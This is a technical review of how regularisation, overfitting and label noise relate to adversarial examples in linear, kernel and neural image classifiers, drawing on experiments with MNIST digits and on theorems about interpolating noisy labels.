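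Adversarial training shifts every example by ε towards the wrong side of the boundary. In Tanay and Griffin's account, weight decay instead rescales the loss without changing the examples' distances from the boundary.

If ‖w‖ = 10, two correctly classified images that lie 2 units and 0.2 units from the boundary have losses of almost zero and 0.13. Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 treats the distances as 1.5 and −0.3, so the losses become almost zero and 3.05, and training concentrates on the nearer image. If weight decay instead reduces ‖w‖ to 1, the losses are 0.13 and 0.60, so the farther image also influences training.

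A penalty inside the loss also has almost no effect on examples that the model still classifies correctly and confidently after the attack. For the logistic loss, each example pulls ‖w‖∗ down with strength ε times the probability that the model gives to the wrong class under attack, which is close to zero for these examples. A penalty outside the loss pulls with strength λ regardless. Goodfellow and colleagues had presented the vanishing pull as a possible advantage of adversarial training. Galloway and colleagues reply that it vanishes only when ε is small, because confident correct predictions are impossible for examples within ε of the boundary.

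They expected training to become unstable at large ε, when the shift puts nearly all the data on the wrong side of the decision boundary. In one of their runs on handwritten 3s and 7s, logistic regression failed to train with an L∞ budget of 0.5. They also suggested that a model might learn to make wrong predictions to keep shrinking its weights. This is doubtful for a linear model when the attack uses the true labels. The logistic loss is convex, so if the average score after the attack is on the wrong side, the average loss must be higher than it would be with all weights at zero.

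A large enough budget makes the weights collapse to zero. Moving the weights slightly away from zero lowers the loss only if the average of y·s(x) exceeds ε‖w‖∗. For balanced classes that average is ½w·(j − i), where i and j are the class means, and it cannot exceed ½‖j − i‖·‖w‖∗. Therefore, zero weights are the best solution once ε reaches half the distance between the means, measured in the attacker's norm. Under an L2 budget this threshold is ½D, the largest average distance that any linear classifier can achieve. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved a threshold for the squared loss that has the same value when the labels are ±1 and the classes are balanced.

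A squared weight penalty has no such threshold. However large λ is, the weights stay above zero unless the class means coincide. Galloway and colleagues preferred weight decay partly for this reason, since in the worst case it only underfits. They also thought that using a single ε for all images in adversarial training was crude, and that ε should depend on how far each example is from its class mean.

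### Adversarial training that still fits the noise

With the squared loss, the position of the penalty decides whether a model fits its training data exactly. Ridge regression minimises the average of (y − w·x)² plus λ‖w‖². Adversarial training minimises the average of

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖∗)²

Take a single training example with x = 1 and y = 1. Ridge regression with λ = 0.1 gives a weight of 0.91, so it misses the label slightly. Adversarial training gives a weight of exactly 1 for every positive ε below 1. This is because expanding the squared adversarial loss gives the term 2ε|y − w·x|·‖w‖∗, which has a corner where the error is zero, and a small penalty on the weights can't move the solution away from that corner.

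Ribeiro and colleagues proved the general version for linear models with more parameters than examples. For perturbations up to a threshold size, which can be computed from the data, adversarial training yields the interpolating solution with the smallest dual norm. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) notes that ridge regression and the lasso, which penalises the L1 norm, approach this kind of solution only as their penalties go to zero. A model can therefore solve an adversarial training problem exactly and still have memorised every mislabelled example. It is also not guaranteed to be robust on new inputs. For the interpolator with the smallest L2 norm, Ribeiro and colleagues' bound on the extra error under an L∞ attack grows with the square root of the number of features.

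When a model has fewer parameters than training examples, adversarial training and weight penalties are much closer. Ribeiro and colleagues give conditions under which adversarial training matches ridge regression or the lasso, including inputs distributed symmetrically around zero and a suitable ε. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, L∞ adversarial training and the lasso gave almost indistinguishable coefficients over the range of penalties.

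### When a vanishing penalty is best

On separable data, a smaller λ can make a linear classifier more robust to attackers by one important measure. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) defines a maximally robust classifier as one that keeps every training example correct under the largest possible ε. For linear models, this is the maximum-margin classifier in the attacker's norm. The paper combines this fact with an earlier theorem by Rosset, Zhu and Hastie to show that, as λ goes to zero, the direction of the penalised solution converges to that of a maximally robust classifier, provided the penalty uses the dual of the attacker's norm. For example, an L1 penalty gives the largest L∞ distance in this limit.

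Weakening an L2 penalty can lower the average signed distance to the boundary while raising the minimum. In one example with four correctly labelled training points, one class contains (4, 1) and (−2, 1), and the other contains (−4, −1) and (2, −1). A very strong penalty turns w towards the difference of the means, (2, 2). The average signed distance is then 1.41, but (−2, 1) and (2, −1) are each 0.71 on the wrong side. As the penalty approaches zero, the boundary becomes horizontal and all four points are exactly 1 unit away on the correct side. The horizontal boundary makes no errors on these points under any perturbation shorter than 1, while the strongly penalised one misclassifies half of them even without a perturbation.

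The same theorem gives a much worse result when a label is wrong. In the earlier example with one mislabelled point among 200, moving from the upright boundary to the maximum-margin one raises the minimum distance from −5 to 0.044, but also causes the collapse in average distance that Tanay and Griffin attribute to overfitting. By their measure, the adversarial distance, stronger regularisation is better in both examples, even though the four-point example has no noise to fit and the stronger penalty ruins the classifier.

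Faghri and colleagues checked the result on 100-dimensional synthetic data, labelled without noise by a random linear rule. Training with a small penalty in the matching norm gave the most robust classifier, and its advantage over mismatched penalties grew as the number of training examples fell. They also showed that the optimiser can regularise training even when λ = 0, because gradient descent run for long enough on separable data approaches the maximum-margin direction in L2.

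Their guarantee covers only perturbations of the training examples. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, robustness worsened as they reduced the coefficient of TRADES, a method related to adversarial training. They hypothesised that larger models and longer training might restore the linear pattern. The comparison is loose in any case, because TRADES penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, not the size of its weights.

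### Which penalty is best as ε grows

Distances to the training points don't determine which penalty gives the lowest robust error on new data. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculated this for linear classifiers trained adversarially with an explicit penalty. They assumed Gaussian inputs and labels from a linear rule, let the number of training examples and the input dimension grow together at a fixed ratio, and tuned λ separately for each penalty.

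An L1 penalty worked better than an L2 penalty against L∞ attacks when ε was large and training data were scarce. An example with 784 pixels shows why. A weight vector with a single nonzero weight of 1 and one with 784 weights of 1/28 both have an L2 norm of 1, so an L2 penalty treats them alike. But their L1 norms are 1 and 28, so an L∞ attacker can lower the second classifier's score 28 times as far.

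Vilucchio and colleagues also penalised the sum of |w|ʳ and varied r, with as many examples as dimensions. The best r moved smoothly from 2 towards 1 as ε grew, so intermediate values worked best against moderate attacks. They also proved a bound on the robust form of overfitting, the gap between robust training error and robust test error. One part of the bound grows with ε times the largest dual norm that the penalty allows, so a matching penalty should reduce this gap too. Bounds of this type are often loose, so the paper's calculations of the actual error are stronger evidence.

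The best regularisation strength also depends on ε. Xing (2023) studied a two-stage method in *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression*. The first stage fits a ridge regression to a small labelled set. The second uses that model to label an unlimited supply of new inputs, then trains the final model adversarially on them. In a simulation with 50 labelled examples and 200 dimensions, the best ridge penalty was near zero for ε = 0, about 1 for ε = 0.3 and about 3 for ε = 0.5. For ε = 0.7 it was too large to fit on the plot.

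Since the penalty that was best against attacks was larger than the one that was best for clean prediction, its benefit cannot come only from reducing clean error. The formula for the adversarial error makes the other source visible. If e² is the expected squared error on clean inputs, including noise, then under an L2 attack the expected squared error is

e² + 2√(2/π)·ε‖w‖e + ε²‖w‖²

The norm of the weights affects adversarial error even when the true weights are known and there is no training sample to overfit. Suppose the true weights have length 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and ε is 0.7, as in Xing's simulation. Using the true weights gives an adversarial error of 0.61. Shrinking them all by 15% makes clean predictions worse but reduces the adversarial error to 0.56. Some of the benefit of regularisation in regression therefore does not come from reducing overfitting.

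This calculation does not carry over directly to classification, because shrinking all the weights and the bias by the same factor leaves the decision boundary unchanged. A penalty affects a classifier's robust error only if it changes the direction of w or the size of the bias relative to w.

### Kernels and neural networks

The equivalence extends most easily to kernel methods, which apply a linear model to features computed from the input. There may be infinitely many features, but a kernel function computes their inner products directly. Xu and colleagues proved that their theorem holds for kernel SVMs if the attacker perturbs the features within the shared budget. With a Gaussian kernel, however, the training data are always separable in the feature space, so the penalised loss is again only an upper bound.

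Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, did the same for regression with a separate budget for each example. The worst-case loss over feature perturbations of size up to ε is (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the norm that kernel ridge regression penalises. Minimising this loss also protects against attacks on the input. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), moving an input by a distance r moves its features by √(2 − 2exp(−γr²)). For γ = 1, a feature budget of 0.142 covers every input perturbation up to 0.1. The protection is conservative because the attacker can also reach combinations of features that no input produces.

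Adversarial training can make it easier to choose what Tanay and Griffin call a proper level of regularisation. The best penalty for kernel ridge regression depends on how noisy the labels are, which is usually unknown. For the adversarial version, Ribeiro and colleagues proved error bounds in which ε can be set without knowing the noise level. In their experiments, this version with its default ε often did about as well as ridge regression tuned by cross-validation.

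For neural networks, the link is only approximate. Galloway and colleagues consider an l-layer network without biases whose ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Multiplying all its weights by a factor a multiplies its outputs by aˡ, so weight decay still rescales the loss. Adversarial training still acts roughly as a shift. An L2 attack lowers the probability of the correct class by about ε times the length of that probability's gradient with respect to the input.

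In a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is w at every input, so a penalty on w controls it directly. A network's gradient varies between inputs, and its weight norm gives only a loose upper limit on the gradient's size. Faghri and colleagues show that their argument also holds for a network that is linear within ε of each training example, with the gradient's dual norm replacing ‖w‖∗. If the network is not linear within that distance, a small perturbation can change the class even when the gradient at the example is almost zero, so keeping the gradient small may only hide the vulnerability.

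## Experiments that vary regularisation in linear and kernel classifiers

Linear classifiers are the best models for testing the overfitting claim, because a formula gives each image's exact distance from the boundary, and gradient masking cannot make the classifier look more robust than it is. In nearly all sweeps on digit images, stronger regularisation moves the boundary away from the data. Reduced overfitting explains part of this movement, but some occurs after the classifier has begun to underfit.

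### Half-noise images with corrupted examples

Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their toy images in each class with pure noise. In the remaining images, only the colour of the right half, black or white, indicates the class. Noise images carry no information about their class, so any classifier gets about half of them wrong on new data, and the lowest possible error rate is 2.5%. The nearest centroid classifier already achieves this, so tilting the boundary cannot improve accuracy on new images. Any adversarial examples that a tilt creates are therefore type 2, the kind that the claim attributes to overfitting.

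A soft-margin SVM had a training error of 2.2% and deviated from the nearest centroid classifier by 2.9°, while a hard-margin SVM made no training errors and deviated by 87.3°. Adversarial distance is proportional to the cosine of this angle, so the soft-margin boundary kept 99.9% of the greatest possible distance and the hard-margin boundary kept 4.7%. To move the average image of one class to the soft-margin boundary, an attacker has to turn its right half mid-grey, which changes every pixel there by almost 0.5. Reaching the hard-margin boundary takes a typical change of 0.016 per pixel, about four of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image.

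The hard-margin SVM could fit the noise because each image has 10,000 pixels and only 500 images are corrupted, so every labelling of the corrupted images has some set of weights that reproduces it. The resulting separation was useless for classifying new images.

The uncorrupted images provide a control, and the SVM that Tanay and Griffin trained on them showed no noticeable tilt. Even a hard-margin boundary would tilt by less than a degree, because the right halves of any two images from opposite classes are 70.7 units apart, while the average left halves differ by only about 0.4. Removing the noise therefore protects the classifier as well as regularisation does, as the overfitting explanation predicts. The problem is artificial, though, because no low-variance direction helps to tell the classes apart.

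### Threes against sevens

Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs to separate MNIST's 3s from its 7s, using seven values of C spaced by factors of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10. The deviation angle rose almost linearly with the logarithm of C, from 0.048 of a right angle under the strongest regularisation to 0.92 under the weakest. Over the same range, the adversarial distance fell from 99.7% of its maximum to about an eighth of it.

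Test error was lowest at C = 10⁻². At the three higher values, the classifier overfitted: training error approached zero while test error rose. If the angle rose exactly linearly, it would be about 44° at the best setting, and the distance to the boundary would be 72% of its maximum. On that estimate, as regularisation goes from weakest to strongest, about two-thirds of the gain in distance comes while test error is falling and the remaining third while it is rising.

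To see which way the boundary tilted, Tanay and Griffin sorted the 783 dimensions perpendicular to the line between the class means into 27 groups by how much the training images vary along them. At C = 10⁻² and just below, the boundary tilted mostly towards high-variance groups. At higher values of C, the tilt shifted towards low-variance groups, and the weights began to look like random noise. The boundary never tilted towards the five groups with no variance, as expected from the geometry of SVMs. This is good evidence that boundary tilting is the mechanism, since a classifier could in principle have overfitted in some other way.

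### Every pair of digits

In 2018 Tanay and Griffin extended the test to all 45 pairs of digits. For each pair they trained 81 SVMs on 3,000 images per class, each with a different value of λ from 0.1 to 10 million. Training error was lowest at small λ, test error was lowest at intermediate λ, and adversarial distance was greatest at large λ.

Tanay and Griffin found that whether weak regularisation tilted the boundary almost to a right angle depended on how hard the two digits were to separate. They contrasted 7s and 9s with 0s and 1s, which are much easier to separate. With a weak penalty, an easy pair has few misclassified training images that a tilt could correct. This comparison supports the overfitting explanation in a way that a sweep of λ alone cannot, because it varies the amount to overfit while keeping the range of penalties the same. The control is rough because pairs of digits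 also differ in how far apart their means are and in which directions have little variance.

### Rescaled pixels

Tanay and Griffin found a case where regularisation failed. They preprocessed the 3s and 7s in two standard ways before training a soft-margin SVM. Pixelwise normalisation rescales every pixel to the same variance. PCA whitening rotates the data onto its principal components, the directions in which it varies, ordered from most to least variance, and then rescales each component to the same variance. For each method they chose the C that performed best.

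The classifiers trained on normalised and whitened images had test errors of 1.2% and 1.5%, slightly lower than those trained on raw pixels. But when Tanay and Griffin converted the weights back to pixel space, the deviation angles were 0.95 and 1.00 of a right angle. The normalised classifier's adversarial distance was about 8% of the maximum, a smaller share than for any of the seven classifiers trained without preprocessing. For the whitened classifier, the distance between an image and its adversarial counterpart was around 10⁻¹⁸.

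This happens because the penalty applies to the rescaled weights, so it penalises tilting towards a low-variance direction no more than tilting towards any other. The normalised classifier relied heavily on a few pixels at the edge, so an attacker could change its answer without touching the digit. Whitening was worse because rounding errors left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and rescaling magnified them enormously. Tanay and Griffin note that setting a minimum variance for rescaling would avoid that extreme.

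They classed these adversarial examples as type 2, but the evidence is incomplete because the less tilted classifiers trained on raw pixels were also slightly less accurate. A less tilted classifier with no loss of accuracy probably exists, since deleting the weights on nearly constant edge pixels should hardly affect accuracy. In any case, low test error did not indicate robustness here, and choosing C by test error did not produce the "proper" level of regularisation that the claim requires.

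### Enlarging the images

Tanay and Griffin used the same digits to test the rival explanation, that adversarial examples come from linear behaviour combined with a large number of pixels. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side by interpolation, added slight noise to every pixel at both sizes and trained an SVM on each set. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits required a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is a typical change per pixel of 0.164 and 0.155. The large images had 51 times as many pixels, but the perturbation was only 6% fainter and remained plainly visible.

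Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity, in *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*, report the same pattern for logistic regression on 3s and 7s at four image sizes from 10 × 10 to 36 × 36. When they divided each distance by the square root of the number of pixels and scaled the penalty with image size, the curves for the four sizes were almost identical.

For an SVM, such a result is almost mathematically guaranteed. Replacing each pixel with a block of b × b copies multiplies every inner product between images by b². This has the same effect on the boundary as multiplying C by b², so enlarging the images only produces classifiers that could also be obtained by varying C on the original images. Interpolation and added noise change this slightly. The experiment refutes the idea that a high pixel count is enough to make a linear classifier vulnerable, but it provides little evidence about large images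 that contain more detail.

It also doesn't carry over to neural networks. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that enlarging digits by copying pixels doesn't change how robust a classifier can be, provided the perturbation budget grows in proportion. In its experiments, however, networks trained in the ordinary way on enlarged digits were far more vulnerable than networks trained on the originals. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), the gradients of networks trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs grew with the square root of the number of pixel values, and vulnerability rose with them. Similarly, in *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026), the average squared change per pixel needed to fool a classifier fell by a factor of 15 on one dataset as resolution rose from 64 to 400. Ordinary training may fail to find a robust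 classifier for larger images even if one exists.

Megyeri and colleagues suggest why the search might be hard even for a linear model. A plane through the origin with random weights of +1 and −1 lies on average about 0.8 units from the all-white image, however many pixels there are. The best plane is √n units away for an image with n pixels, or 28 units for an MNIST digit. Training usually starts from random weights, so the boundary begins very close to the data and has to move a long way. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) finds that high dimension can make linear regression either more brittle or more robust, depending largely on how the size of the weights changes.

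### Logistic regression under FGSM

Galloway and colleagues measured error rates under attack instead of distances. They returned to an experiment by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in which logistic regression on 3s and 7s misclassified 99% of test digits under FGSM with ε = 0.25. FGSM is the strongest possible L∞ attack on a linear model, so these are exact worst-case error rates for the test set.

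| Training | Clean test error | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 1.6% | 99% |
| Difference of class means, no further training | about 5.2% | about 60% |
| Same starting point, then L2 weight decay | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, strong L2 weight decay | about 4% | 64% |
| Random start, strong L1 weight decay | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | about 4% | about 29% |

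The error under attack fell from 99% to 59% with L2 weight decay, but most of that drop came from the initialisation. Galloway and colleagues initialised the weights to the average 3 minus the average 7, which is the direction of the nearest centroid classifier. That alone reduced the error under attack to about 60%. Training with the penalty then improved clean accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged. The run from random weights is better evidence for weight decay itself, because training with the penalty had to reach a similar direction without that initialisation.

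These gains fit the overfitting explanation poorly. Less overfitting should have lowered clean test error or at least left it unchanged, but the error more than doubled in every row below the baseline. Galloway and colleagues describe the untrained difference of means as underfitting. An intermediate penalty may have avoided the increase in error, but the comparison doesn't include one. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, most of the improvement probably comes from replacing type 1 examples with type 0.

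The perturbation budget is also large. If no pixel hits the limits of its range, an L∞ change of 0.25 to all 784 pixels has an L2 length of 7, more than the 4.6 that fooled 99% of digits in the image-size test. Galloway and colleagues judged the attacked images ambiguous even to people, and the average 3 was clearly visible in perturbed 7s. The error rate of 59%, though worse than guessing, is therefore less serious than it looks. Because the changes are so visible, the experiment also does not test the claim about the strongest adversarial examples, which are supposed to be nearly invisible.

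Adversarial training did better than L2 weight decay against FGSM at about the same clean error, but much worse against an attack that changes only a few pixels. Galloway and colleagues set the pixels with the most extreme weights to white, and about 20 such changes were enough to defeat the adversarially trained classifier. The undefended model resisted this attack, and the model with L2 weight decay held up reasonably well against both attacks.

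Dual norms explain the trade-off between robustness to L∞ attacks and robustness to attacks on a few pixels. Training against an L∞ attacker favours a few large weights, which an attacker limited to a few pixels can exploit. An L1 penalty also favours such weights, and the L1-decayed classifier had the same weakness, so the 43% in the table overstates its general robustness.

### The best penalty for accuracy and for robustness

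Megyeri and colleagues tested the intermediate penalties missing from this comparison by training logistic regression on 3s and 7s with L2 coefficients from 0 to 1. The distance to the boundary was greatest at the largest coefficients, while accuracy tended to fall as the coefficient rose. Tuning the coefficient for accuracy alone will therefore give a value too low for robustness.

Megyeri and colleagues also tracked each model during training. Accuracy settled long before distance did. When they trained on the digits without a penalty, distance rose, peaked and then fell as the weights grew, which they attribute to noisy examples gaining influence. This looks like overfitting, and stopping training early would have avoided some of it.

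Their second dataset had no noisy examples, just two Gaussian classes with means √n apart and the same variance in every direction. At 784 dimensions the classes hardly overlap, and the same boundary is best for both accuracy and distance from the data. Weak regularisation still left the boundary too close to the data in high dimensions. They attribute this to the loss being almost zero once every example is on the correct side and the weights are fairly large. Moving the boundary then barely changes the loss, so the optimiser has only a very small gradient to follow. A weight penalty helps here, even with no mislabelled points to ignore, because it keeps the loss sensitive to the boundary's position. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) proves that ridge penalties can also reduce robust error on noiseless data, so the benefit does not depend on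 a slow optimiser.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compares weakly and strongly regularised versions of several classifiers, with settings chosen to give similar test accuracy. The linear and kernel classifiers are a linear SVM, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, logistic regression and a ridge classifier. On images of the digits 8 and 9, with an L2 attack budget of 1, the strongly regularised version of all four made fewer errors under attack. The significance levels imply that this happened in all ten random splits of the data. The same held for detecting Android malware from 5,000 yes-or-no features, where the attacker could only add features to a malicious app. This extends the result beyond images, and to a budget that counts changed features.

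This work also tested whether perturbations made for one model fool another trained on separate data. On average, perturbations made for the strongly regularised versions did so more often than those made for the weakly regularised ones. Weaknesses that come from quirks of a model's own training sample should transfer poorly, so the result supports overfitting as the source of the additional vulnerability under weak regularisation. It also shows that strongly regularised models are still quite vulnerable, and that they share this vulnerability.

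Regularisation also affects robust overfitting. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) reports that, for linear classifiers trained adversarially on MNIST with an L1 penalty, the gap between error on attacked training images and error on attacked test images shrank as the penalty's weight λ rose. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a more robust classifier, because the gap also shrinks if training error rises towards test error.

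### What nearly separable digits can show

A straight boundary classifies about 98% of new 3s and 7s correctly, and a weakly regularised one fits nearly all the training digits. On such a task, the boundary can tilt a long way without losing much accuracy. The experiments can therefore establish that overfitting produces strong adversarial examples in some classifiers and that a weight penalty removes these examples. They can also show the mechanism directly, because the angle, the distances and the directions of tilt can all be computed.

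These experiments cannot show how much of the vulnerability on harder tasks has the same origin. On those tasks, the most accurate linear boundary may be steeply tilted, as in the earlier example with two Gaussian classes. Digits also have unusually distinct means, so even a template made from two average images classifies about 95% of 3s and 7s correctly, which is more than one would expect for photographs of cats and dogs.

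Linear classifiers and deep networks also differ in their ratio of data to parameters. A linear classifier that separates MNIST 3s from 7s has 785 parameters and about 12,000 training images, so it can overfit only a few hard-to-classify examples. A deep network can fit even random labels. Its vulnerability might come from much more severe overfitting or from something that linear models don't have, and regularisation sweeps on 3s and 7s cannot distinguish the two.

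### Kernel classifiers

Kernel methods come closer to the flexibility of networks, since they can draw curved boundaries and fit every training label exactly. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, varied the penalty in kernel ridge regression. This method learns one set of coefficients α per training image by solving

(K + λI)α = Y

where K contains the kernel's value for every pair of training images and Y contains the labels. As λ approaches zero, the model comes to fit every label exactly. They used the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), kept the length scale σ fixed and attacked each model with PGD.

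Strong penalties (large λ) could improve accuracy under the larger perturbations on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (handwritten digits), but brought no consistent benefit on SVHN (photographed house numbers). Small and moderate values of λ made little difference to robustness on any dataset, and the much larger values that helped also lowered clean accuracy. No single λ was best for all datasets and perturbation budgets.

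Robustness improved mainly after clean accuracy had begun to fall, so the gain resembles the one in the underfitting part of the linear results. If fitting the training labels too closely were the main problem, robustness should have improved as soon as λ rose above zero. Yadav and colleagues observe that a model may fit its training data exactly or almost exactly and still be robust on test data.

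Other settings had effects that overfitting alone would not predict. With the Laplacian kernel, a smaller σ generally made the classifier more robust against strong attacks, sometimes at the expense of clean accuracy. Reducing σ makes each training image's influence more local and the model more flexible, whereas a penalty makes it less flexible. Smoother kernels were also less robust on three of the four datasets. The training loss also had a large effect. On KMNIST with ε = 40/255, kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy and kernel ridge regression kept 12.5%, both with Gaussian kernels.

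Unlike linear classifiers, kernel machines can suffer from gradient masking. Yadav and colleagues checked their tuned models with an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. They found no masking in the kernel machines themselves, but severe masking in an approximation to the Laplacian kernel that uses random features to reduce computation. On KMNIST with ε = 8/255, one such classifier had 84.6% accuracy under PGD but only 30.1% under the gradient-estimating attack. The sweeps of λ and σ used only PGD, so some of the apparent gains at extreme settings could shrink under a different attack.

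## Theorems on fitting noisy data and adversarial error

A model that fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, gives a wrong answer at each mislabelled example, however accurate it is elsewhere. An attacker can fool the model by moving an input onto one of these examples. Several theorems use this fact to prove lower bounds on adversarial error. Some hold for any kind of model, which the experiments on digits could not establish. But the most general theorems require far more data, or far fewer dimensions, than real image collections have.

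### Wrong answers close to every input

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, considered two classes whose inputs fill a bounded region. Every input has some chance of getting a wrong label, meaning one that differs from the output of the most accurate possible classifier. They studied a classifier that interpolates the training data and is also consistent, meaning that the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the best classifier shrinks to zero as the training set grows. Yet for any distance, however small, a large enough training set will almost certainly leave a point of disagreement within that distance of every input.

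The proof covers the region with a finite number of small balls. Each ball has some chance of receiving a mislabelled training example, so with enough examples every ball gets one, and the classifier reproduces the wrong label there.

Szegedy and colleagues had compared this pattern to the rational numbers. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained why training would produce it. Exact fitting of noisy labels is one possible explanation.

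Belkin and colleagues analyse an interpolation method whose errors can occupy a negligible volume and still extend far from a mislabelled example. The method divides the space into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) with training examples at the corners, and interpolates linearly between their labels. If one corner has a wrong label and the others are right, the output is wrong only where the mislabelled corner has more than half the weight. In d dimensions that region fills 1/2ᵈ of the simplex, which is less than a millionth for d = 20, but it extends halfway along every edge from that corner.

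### How many examples it takes

Suppose that 1% of labels are wrong and that the neighbourhood an attacker can reach around an image holds 0.1% of the data. Each training example then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being mislabelled and lying in that neighbourhood. With 50,000 examples, the chance of at least one such example is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. With 500,000, it is 99%. At a constant noise rate, more data therefore makes an interpolating classifier easier to fool.

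Sanyal and colleagues proved a theorem along these lines. Suppose that k balls of radius ρ together contain a share c₁ of the data, that each holds at least c₂/k of it, and that no ball mixes the two classes. If labels are wrong at rate η and the number of examples is at least

(k / ηc₂) · log(k/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates the data has a robust error of at least c₁ for perturbations up to 2ρ. With 100 balls that each hold 1% of the data, 1% label noise and δ = 5%, about 76,000 examples are enough to make every input vulnerable.

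Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed the assumptions about how the data cluster. They take any bounded region that holds a share μ of the data and count the balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If that number is N, then

(8N / μη) · log(2N/δ)

examples guarantee a robust error of at least μ/4 at a budget of ρ. The extra generality has a price. For 100 balls that cover all the data, this bound requires about 660,000 examples and guarantees an error of only 25%.

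The number of balls is the weak point of both theorems. If digit images filled the 784-dimensional unit cube evenly, covering it for an L∞ budget of 0.2 would take 5⁷⁸⁴ balls, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Paleka and Sanyal's rougher estimate of the sample size is 10⁷⁸⁴. Each ball would then hold almost none of the data, rather than the 0.1% assumed above. Real images cluster, so fewer balls are needed, and a single dense ball can be enough to guarantee some robust error. If a tenth of the data lie within one such ball and 1% of labels are wrong, about 30,000 examples guarantee a robust error of at least 2.5%, with 95% probability.

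Even with clustering, the theorem does not describe real networks well. In earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded on about 80% of inputs with a budget of 0.004 when 10% of the labels were wrong, and with a budget of 0.001 when 70% were wrong. The noise rate rose sevenfold as the budget fell to a quarter, so for data in k dimensions the theorem's scaling would require 4ᵏ ≈ 7, or k ≈ 1.4. Paleka and Sanyal consider fewer than two dimensions unrealistic for photographs.

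They also proved that the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. For inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, they describe a classifier that fits 1.01ᵈ noisy examples exactly, yet its robust error approaches zero as d grows, for any L2 budget below 1/4. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere lie far apart, so the classifier can be wrong at every noisy example while almost no other input is within the L2 budget of one. If d is 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion. In high dimensions, the harm from fitting noise therefore depends on how a model fits it.

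### How networks fit noise

Networks become vulnerable with much smaller amounts of noisy data than these theorems require. Sanyal and colleagues took one image of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training images from them by adding random pixel noise, and flipped some of the labels. They then trained a small network and attacked it with PGD. When the pixel noise was weak, all the images of a class were nearly identical, so the network could not fit the wrong labels, and its clean and robust error stayed low. When the pixel noise was strong, the network used it to tell the images apart and fitted every label. At some rates of label noise, its clean error was still close to zero, but its robust error rose sharply.

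This suggests that wrong labels do harm only if the network fits them, although stronger pixel noise also changes the task. Consistent with this, the network had far fewer adversarial examples early in training, when it had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones. In the network's last hidden layer, the later adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training images. On the full MNIST dataset, too, robust error rose much faster with label noise than clean error did.

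Paleka and Sanyal illustrate what may be happening with a two-dimensional example in which all the data lie on a horizontal line. One family of classifiers can fit a mislabelled point by changing the output on a tiny interval around it, which leaves only nearby inputs vulnerable. Another family can change the output only on T-shaped regions, with the foot of the T on the mislabelled point and its wide bar just above the line. Every input below the bar is vulnerable to a small upward move, and a training set a few times larger than 1/η is enough to make a substantial share of the data vulnerable.

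The bar of the T lies in a direction in which the data do not vary, just as a tilted boundary lies close to the data along such directions. It may therefore be the non-linear counterpart of boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin had in mind, though Paleka and Sanyal present the T only as an illustration. They conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, the number of examples needed grows polynomially with the dimension, rather than exponentially.

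Adversarial training seems to stop a network from fitting some of the label noise. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted all the training labels, while an adversarially trained one got 997 training examples wrong, 994 of which had randomised labels. But about 8,100 of the 9,000 random labels would be wrong, so the adversarially trained network apparently still fitted most of the wrong labels.

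### Human labelling errors

Sanyal et al. and Paleka and Sanyal both proved their bounds for uniform label noise, where every label is equally likely to be wrong. This kind of noise is close to the worst case. Paleka and Sanyal compared it with an adversary who chooses which examples to mislabel. With twice the perturbation budget and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor, uniform noise causes at least half as much robust error as the adversary does.

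Paleka and Sanyal tested human labelling errors on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each label was the majority vote of three people. About 9% of these labels were wrong on CIFAR-10 and about 40% on CIFAR-100. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks until they fitted every label, then attacked the networks with PGD. On both datasets, human errors reduced robustness less than uniform noise at the same rate. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

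The likely reason is that people mislabel unusual images. Paleka and Sanyal found that the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images had higher memorisation scores than average, meaning that a network was less likely to get them right unless it had trained on them. A wrong label in a sparse part of the input space puts few other inputs at risk. In a one-dimensional example, half the data lie in A intervals and the other half in B intervals, where B is much larger than A. If all the wrong labels are in the sparse half, some classifier fits them exactly with a robust error of the order of A/B. But uniform noise at the same overall rate makes every interpolating classifier vulnerable on a substantial share of inputs.

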